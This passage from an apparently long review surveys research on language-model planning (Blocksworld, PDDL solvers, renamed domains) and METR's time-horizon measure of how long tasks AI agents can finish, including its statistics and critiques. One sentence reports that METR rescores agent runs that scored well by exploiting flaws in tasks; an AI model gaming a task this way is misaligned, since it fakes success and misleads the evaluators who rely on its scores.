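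Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems when random strings replaced all the names. Its chain of thought showed that it often recognised the domain anyway, such as when it identified Sokoban from the structure of the rules. But it never recognised four of the eight domains and lost only seven problems in total in those four, so its success doesn't depend on recognising a familiar puzzle.

These results make it hard to maintain that models only retrieve plans. No training text could have contained the plan for a newly generated problem written in random strings, and some of the valid plans were hundreds of steps long. The models may still have retrieved general strategies. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, which always works but can waste many moves. People also use remembered strategies when they plan, so using one doesn't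 show that the model wasn't planning.

The Stanford report remarked that foundation models were not trained to make high-level plans, but this may not be true of GPT-5. Corrêa and colleagues think its improvement over GPT-4.1 probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning. Those problems may have included planning puzzles, so the results don't show that planning emerges without any practice.

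The older criticism that language models offer no guarantees still applies. A model can return an invalid plan without warning or fail to find a plan that exists. It also needs a cluster of specialised processors, while a classical planner typically solves these problems in seconds on one ordinary processor core.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the shortest plan

In April 2026, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a model's plans are also short. They tested Gemini 3 Pro and LAMA on four series of Blocksworld problems. The abstract reports that language models "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision". The detailed results are more mixed:

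| Series | Problems | LAMA: valid plans | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: optimal plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High Towers: one goal block, ever taller towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest: one goal block in each of many towers | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest: two goal blocks in each tower | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge: more and taller towers, more goal blocks | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |

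Gemini produced valid plans for 61 of the 174 problems, and LAMA for 24. The claim about near-perfect optimality applies only to problems that Gemini solved, and only in two of the series, High Towers and the Grand Challenge, where every valid plan was optimal. In Harvest, five of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, and one used 456 actions when 268 would have been enough.

The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for Harvest, with 21% solved optimally. The 21% matches the nine optimal plans out of 43, but the appendix has only 14 valid plans, a success rate of 33%. The 33% figure is more credible because the appendix lists each valid plan.

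LAMA's poor results are partly due to a limit of 60 seconds per problem. Bohnet and colleagues measured about 47 tokens of reasoning per step. At that ratio, Gemini would write 23,500 tokens for a 500-step plan, which would take about four minutes at 100 tokens per second, or four times LAMA's limit. When Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes, it solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 35. Gemini's lead in Blocksworld seems real, but much smaller than the 60-second comparison suggests.

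The problems are also easy to break into parts. In every series except Interleaved Harvest, each goal block is in its own tower, so the solver can uncover the blocks one at a time without any decision affecting the rest. A short program that followed this procedure would solve all of these problems optimally without search. LAMA lacks the procedure because it is built to work on any domain. Gemini appears to use it, since summaries of its reasoning show it listing the blocks above each goal block and removing them in order, and the length of its reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan.

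Interleaved Harvest is a better test of planning because the goal blocks obstruct one another. The shortest plan moves some of them straight to their final place while clearing others. Gemini usually failed to do this and produced plans 25% to 35% longer than necessary. LAMA found optimal plans for the problems with eight and ten towers, but Gemini did not.

Gemini's most impressive result here is that it correctly carried out a procedure for hundreds of steps from a shuffled list of facts. It did nearly as well without the familiar vocabulary, solving 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge problems when the researchers rewrote them as operations on an abstract graph, compared with 16 in the original form. These results are good evidence that it keeps track of changing states, but weaker evidence that it can search for a plan when no simple procedure works.

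### Questions about every possible plan

To find a plan, a solver needs only one sequence of actions that works. Other questions are about all possible sequences, such as whether any of them reaches the goal. Planning researchers also look for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every valid plan. In the example with b6 and b2, "b4 is clear" is a landmark because nobody can uncover b2 without lifting b4.

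Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, a paper from July, present evidence that these questions call on a separate ability. They gave 11 open-weight models 1,040 questions of eight types, then analysed the answers with methods from educational testing. If planning were a single ability θ, the chance of a correct answer to a question of difficulty d would be

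P = σ(θ − d),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had two abilities instead:

P = σ(θ₁ − d₁) × σ(θ₂ − d₂).

Because the terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.9 and 0.2, the chance of success is 18%, and perfecting the first ability raises it only to 20%.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on local questions, such as whether an action is possible now and what state it leads to. They hardly improved performance on questions about reachability (whether a state can be reached at all) and landmarks (conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point). Giving the models files for listing visited states and dead ends didn't help much.

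The evidence for exactly two abilities is moderate. The two-ability formula correctly predicted 86.1% of outcomes on held-out questions, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability formula. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models. The pattern fits o1-preview's difficulty with impossible problems, since showing that no plan exists also requires reasoning about every sequence of actions.

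### How much do names still matter?

In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues reported that renaming the actions and facts in 40 small Blocksworld problems, while leaving the problems otherwise identical, cut a language model's success rate from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible after the renaming.

The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, which dates from 2024 and is not a reasoning model, and it could write at most 2,048 tokens. With only 40 problems, the size of the drop is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 52% to 80% for the original names and from 26% to 55% for the new ones. The result therefore says little about current models, and other studies suggest that the strongest ones depend much less on names:

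| Model | Problems | Original names | New names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocksworld | 97.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 40 small Blocksworld | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 in eight domains | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 | 360 in eight domains | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 in eight domains | 68.1% | 64.2% |

The new names were misleading words for GPT-4 and meaningless strings for the other models. The problems also differ in difficulty, so only the drop within each row is informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were meaningless. Familiar names seem to reduce how much reasoning a capable model needs, whereas GPT-4 could hardly plan without them.

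### Handing the search to a solver

A model can also leave the search to a classical planner. The model writes the problem in PDDL, and the harness runs the planner and returns the plan or error message like any other tool result. This suits language models because they can read informal requests and write code, and it avoids long calculations in which they might make mistakes.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. The system gets an everyday description of the task, with the names of the actions but not their preconditions or effects, and must infer the rest. The model writes the PDDL files, checks their syntax, runs Fast Downward, and can use a second model call to check whether the resulting plan makes sense. The model itself chooses what to repair next, for up to 50 rounds. The system produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared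 with 74.5% for the best method in which a model wrote the plan directly.

The solver guarantees only that the plan fits the PDDL description. If a model writes the unstack action but omits the condition that the block must be clear, the solver could return a plan that is impossible with real blocks. In the example with b6 and b2, it could return a four-action plan that begins by pulling b4 out from under b7 and b1. Laule and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in a task about rings on pegs, where models often tried to move a ring from underneath another.

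*SokoBench* shows the same weakness. Giving GPT-5-mini a solver improved its results on long corridors only slightly. The model's PDDL contained syntax errors in just seven of 320 runs, but it often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the solver correctly solved a different puzzle from the one the model was given.

La Malfa and colleagues tested how much a solver helps newer models. In their system, a model turns a request into PDDL and revises it up to four times using feedback from the solver and a validator. The first four rows below are planning problems from PlanBench. The last three are scheduling problems from a Google benchmark, which are difficult because they require satisfying several constraints at once.

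| Success rate (%) | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
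| Planning a trip | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

The solver greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on the planning problems but made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already scored close to perfect without it. GPT-5.4's scores without the solver are suspiciously low, since it did worse on Mystery Blocksworld than o1-preview did in 2024. The amount of reasoning GPT-5.4 did may therefore matter as much as the solver.

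Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answers matched a reference solution. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rate varied by as much as 12 points, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. The trip-planning scores also depend on how a model counts travel days, which the benchmark does not define clearly.

### Does the solver's plan count as the system's own?

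If the harness counts as part of the agent, so does the solver, and the agent has produced the plan itself. Few people would treat a chess program's use of a separate search routine as a reason to deny that the program chooses its moves.

Kambhampati and colleagues' distinction between knowing what actions do and assembling them into a plan is useful for assessing the model alone. In PDDLCoder, the model works out what the actions do and Fast Downward assembles them into a plan, so each does part of the planning. The model's part is also hard, as the impossible plans show. Kambhampati and colleagues objected to using a model only as a translator, partly because such systems inherit the solver's limits. If PDDL can't express the task or the search is too large, the system can't use the model's other knowledge.

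Without the solver, GPT-5.4's average across the four PlanBench tests falls from 97.5% to 27.8%, so it relied on the solver for most of its successful plans in that experiment. Gemini 3 Flash did not need the solver, since its average barely changes without it.

How much a system relies on people is separate from whether it uses a solver. In the solver experiment in *SokoBench*, people wrote and checked the PDDL domain, and the model only had to describe each corridor. PDDLCoder also used a solver, but it had to write the domain as well, so it relied less on people. In both cases, the developers had already decided to use a planner. A general coding assistant that recognised a planning problem and chose to run a planner would rely on people even less.

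Many tasks don't allow this approach, because nobody can predict what each action will do. A coding assistant often learns what is wrong with a program only by running it, and then has to change its plan. PlanBench includes a small test of replanning after an unexpected change, which GPT-4 passed 48.1% of the time. In the larger comparisons by Corrêa and colleagues and by Bohnet and colleagues, models have to produce a complete plan before any action is carried out.

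## How long a task can these systems finish on their own?

METR, an evaluation organisation, gives AI agents tasks that require them to adjust to results as they go, and measures the length of each task by how long it takes a person. According to press accounts of its November 2026 results, the best models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. METR chose these tasks because a program can score the results.

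### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long human experts typically need.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks such as implementing a function or training a classifier. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2.

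METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, with a limit on time and tokens. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and human reviewers look for runs that scored well by exploiting a flaw in the task, and the reviewers rescore those runs where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

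Here p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes people t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is one half. α reflects the system's overall ability, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. The curve crosses 50% where α = β log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is

h₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the same curve:

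h_q = h₅₀ × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/β).

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope β of 0.6. For an 80% success rate, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. The corresponding task length is two hours halved 2.31 times, or about 24 minutes. The same curve predicts success on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

These numbers are close to GPT-5's. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. The two horizons imply a slope of about 0.57.

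### What the number does not mean

The horizon differs from the time an agent spends working. METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up.

A system can also fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon. In the two-hour example, the curve reaches 99% success only for tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

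Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a particular model, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When METR ran a system repeatedly on one task, the runs all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and the runs were otherwise independent, the figure would be about 60%.

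METR times people who are new to the task. A regular employee who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced professional's job.

### From seconds to hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models up to early 2026.

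| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
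| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first two rows come from METR's original set of 170 tasks. The rows from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, which is why GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the one METR first published. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

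METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, which makes it 3.6 times longer each year. On the revised tasks, it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days for those released since 2024, a rate that would multiply the horizon by 17 in a year. The faster doubling among recent models suggests that progress has sped up, but these estimates are based on fewer models, and Cotra still thought in January 2026 that the evidence for a faster trend was ambiguous.

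By then METR was running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed few. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

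Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had been 14.5 hours.

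### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of public models on abilities that bear on whether AI can speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information for its main figures, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold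 in a year.

Both accounts compare this with a doubling time of about four months, which they attribute to METR's original chart. The original figure was seven months, and four months is the rate since 2023 on the January 2026 tasks. Growth has therefore continued at about the recent pace or slightly faster.

A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the previous suite, so the result depends heavily on the new long tasks and on how well METR knows how long they take humans. With intervals as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, the difference between 30 hours and 50 means little.

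Cotra made two forecasts of the horizon at the end of 2026. In January, her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40. In March, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed that it would exceed 100 hours. The reported week is at the high end of the January forecast but well below the March one.

### Tasks that call for judgement

The November suite also included work whose quality no program can check quickly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

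Models might be weaker here because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a fast, automatic check. A test suite provides one for a program, but nothing similar exists for a choice of research direction. The tasks used to measure the time horizon are also scored automatically, so they resemble the problems on which developers can most easily train models. A week-long horizon on those tasks is a poor guide to how long a model can work well without quick feedback on whether it is on the right track.

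The result on evaluation design doesn't show how close the models were to producing a useful design, because the count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get much better. METR's staff also know what evaluations they already have and which gaps they want to fill, so a competent outsider might find it hard to impress them.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse models being worse at something with models not improving at it. Todd's best example is LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research that resembles METR's philosophical task. It compares how models and experts score the same set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. That date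 could easily be wrong by a year or more, but the improvement is evidence that these abilities aren't stuck. However, agreement with experts can't show that a model judges better than they do.

Todd also points to TasteVal, which tests judgement in choosing experiments. A model with better judgement needs less computing power to reach the same result, and Todd reports that progress on the benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. However, each TasteVal task ends in a number that shows how well the experiments worked. Perhaps models struggle less with judgement than with tasks that have no measurable outcome.

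### Does a longer task always mean a harder one?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can bend but never go down:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and it is the same for all the systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a half-hour task in METR's suite was barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one.

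Where success rates barely change with task length, a small improvement can produce a large jump in the horizon. Suppose a system succeeds on 52% of 3-minute tasks and 49% of 30-minute tasks, so that its 50% horizon is about 14 minutes. A system that scored three percentage points lower at every length would have a horizon below 3 minutes, and one that scored two points higher would have a horizon above 30 minutes. Those two systems would be only five points apart, but their horizons would differ more than tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger gain in ability.

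Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. The curves predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Horizon estimates changed most for six systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

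So the finding casts doubt on part of the historical series, but it gives little reason to doubt the recent figures and doesn't undermine the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability, α, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

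f could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond about 30 hours, where the old suite has no tasks. A flat stretch could let horizons grow from one week to one month with little improvement in the models, while a steep one could keep horizons nearly unchanged despite large improvements. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the plot of difficulty against human time alongside any new horizons, which would let readers spot such stretches.

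METR had already accepted part of the criticism. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) wrote that a flexible curve would be better, but that it hadn't used one partly to keep the method easy to understand. METR later fitted a separate flexible curve to each system, which didn't beat a straight line with a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian think their version succeeded because all the systems share one curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post, notes that many different curves of success against task length lead to the same exponential trend.

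The January note also concedes a problem with the 80% horizon. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the same slope has to fit a system's results on easy and hard tasks. If a new model starts solving some very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it has got no worse at anything. This may help explain the first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 3 minutes, a 14-fold gap compared with about 5.5-fold for GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that giving every system the same slope predicted held-out results better on all but one of their measures. Differences in slope between models are therefore probably mostly noise, and the wider gap may not mean that reliability has fallen sharply relative to ability. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, goes further,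 arguing that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

Gregory Lewis also raises a more philosophical objection to inferring ability from the chart in his essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026). He points out that a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but no scale of AI capability has this property. On this view, METR can show that horizons grow exponentially, but "AI is improving exponentially" has no definite meaning. Lewis seems right, but the objection matters less to someone who only wants to know which tasks a system can finish.

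### How well does METR know the human times?

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, though people typically make only about four attempts per task and some attempts fail. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no usable times, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The human times are least reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite.

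ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis in November with this uncertainty included, and the confidence intervals on the horizons became 14% wider. But if METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

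METR's figures for task length average only the successful human attempts, so they leave out someone who gives up after six hours and would have needed longer. The figures therefore understate both task lengths and horizons. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR describes an error in the other direction, because people who already know a project would finish faster than the people it times. Which error is larger depends partly on whether the systems should be compared with an employee who knows the project or with a newcomer.

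Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. The reason is simple. If every human time is too short by the same factor k, every horizon is too short by that factor as well, and

log₂(k × h) = log₂ k + log₂ h.

On a logarithmic chart, the correction moves all the points up by the same distance, so the slope of the trend doesn't change. The doubling time can change only if the error grows or shrinks with task length.

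ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times it recorded would be shorter than typical experts need. Recent horizons would then be too low compared with early ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. Guessing times that are too long for the longest tasks would have the opposite effect. So few long tasks have been timed on people that it is hard to tell whether either has happened.

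### How much depends on the choice of tasks?

The reanalysis changed the human times but kept METR's tasks. Changing the tasks affects the results more. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR changed its harness software at the same time but found that this explained only a small part of the differences. It concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and that it had never precisely defined the population of tasks it wanted to sample.

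Most tasks in the suite involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A critic replying to this argument on Transformer, an AI news site, objects that the results from other fields don't provide independent support. The critic says that many of the estimates of how long those tasks take people are also guesses, that the tasks have similar problems with realism, and that AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks.

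In some fields, task length may not predict difficulty well enough for a time horizon to make sense. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video, but a question about it may be trivial. Nguyen and Fithian also report that Mertens and colleagues found the same weak relation in April 2026 for a broad range of job tasks. Even within software, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. This affects how far any of these scores carry over to ordinary work.

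Forecasting from the trend is riskier still. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the data from the January 2026 suite. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. METR defends its exponential curve because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data could put the ceiling almost anywhere. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but weaker reasons to expect the same rate for another two years, since an S-shaped curve also looks exponential until its growth starts to slow.

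### Tasks longer than a week

METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down for much longer projects, which are often more like the thousand separate problems than one coherent task.

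Debugging one failing test takes about an hour and can't usefully be split between several people, because each step depends on what the earlier steps revealed. A simple browser game might take a day, and its parts still interfere with one another. But a team can divide a month's work on an online shop, with one person building the checkout and another the stock list. If most year-long projects can be divided this way, a system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some instances of a model planning and assigning the work and others carrying it out.

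Cotra doubts that this would work fully, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written instructions don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding could itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than a human team would. They had also already produced a C compiler and a port of a large game, either of which would take a person weeks or months, although the results were imperfect. Both tasks had unusually exact specifications. Cotra suggests that the horizon for such work was already above 100 hours in March 2026, when METR measured 12 hours on its own suite.

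One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. If fifty people could finish one person's year of work in two weeks, the task would count as two weeks long. Work on a mathematical conjecture that took one person a year, and that extra people couldn't speed up, would still count as a year long.

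## Why does success become less reliable as the number of steps grows?

Every step in a task is another chance to make a mistake. If a single mistake can spoil the result, a system that almost never fails at any one step will still fail most long tasks. How fast the success rate falls depends on whether the system can correct its mistakes and whether the steps get harder in longer tasks.

### The argument that errors compound

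Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has used this reasoning to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, LeCun's slides for a seminar at New York University give the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

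assuming that errors are independent. The same formula applies to the steps of a task. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a run of 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model's output might instead correct itself as it goes along.

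Repairing mistakes makes long runs much more reliable. If a system notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes, each step leaves a lasting error with probability e(1 − r). If e = 0.01 and the system repairs nine mistakes in ten, that probability is 0.001, and the 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the system still makes an average of one mistake per run.

The argument that errors compound is weakest when each token counts as a step. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 tracked 1,000 room swaps, it wrote a median of 27,700 tokens and got all five documents right. If any wrong token ruined the answer, even a 50% chance of success at that length would require an error rate of about one in 40,000 tokens. But much of the wording in a chain of thought could change without harm, and a model can correct a mistake a few lines later.

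The formula also has an encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around to get the number of steps a system can complete with success rate s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p.

For s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. That improvement would look trivial on a test of single steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so the length of tasks can grow at a steady exponential rate even as the gains in accuracy per step get smaller.

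### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people. Ord supposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however far it has got. (A minute here is a minute of human time.) Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

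S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has one chance in four of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the estimates. He also found that the half-life curve, which has one parameter fewer than METR's own curve, fit the data about as well.

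GPT-5 fits the model less well. METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, or 0.18 of the 50% horizon. This ratio is typical, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, puts 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons. But the ratio for any one AI system is uncertain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted METR's older data with different weights, and its curve for GPT-5 implies a ratio of about 0.29.

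A low ratio means that the agent fails more short tasks than its half-life predicts, and fewer long ones. The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, although the hazard is constant within every task. Nearly all its failures on short tasks come from the harder half. On tasks of several hours, it almost always fails the harder half, so most of its successes come from the easier half, and its success rate then falls slowly.

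Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote but later drew a different conclusion. A new analysis of METR's data used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ).

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

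Zhao shows that this doesn't follow. In the example with two kinds of task, the combined curve also looks like a falling hazard. Zhao proves that if a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon no longer than a quarter of its 50% horizon, it could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, or equally from tasks with rising hazards. GPT-5's ratio is therefore good evidence that tasks differ a lot, but no evidence about whether the agent gets more or less error-prone as it works.

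The choice of curve matters most for work that needs very high reliability. For GPT-5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes. A METR-style curve through both published figures gives about 30 seconds, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives about 14 seconds. Ord cites fits that differ by a factor of 20 and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Carrying out a plan that somebody else made

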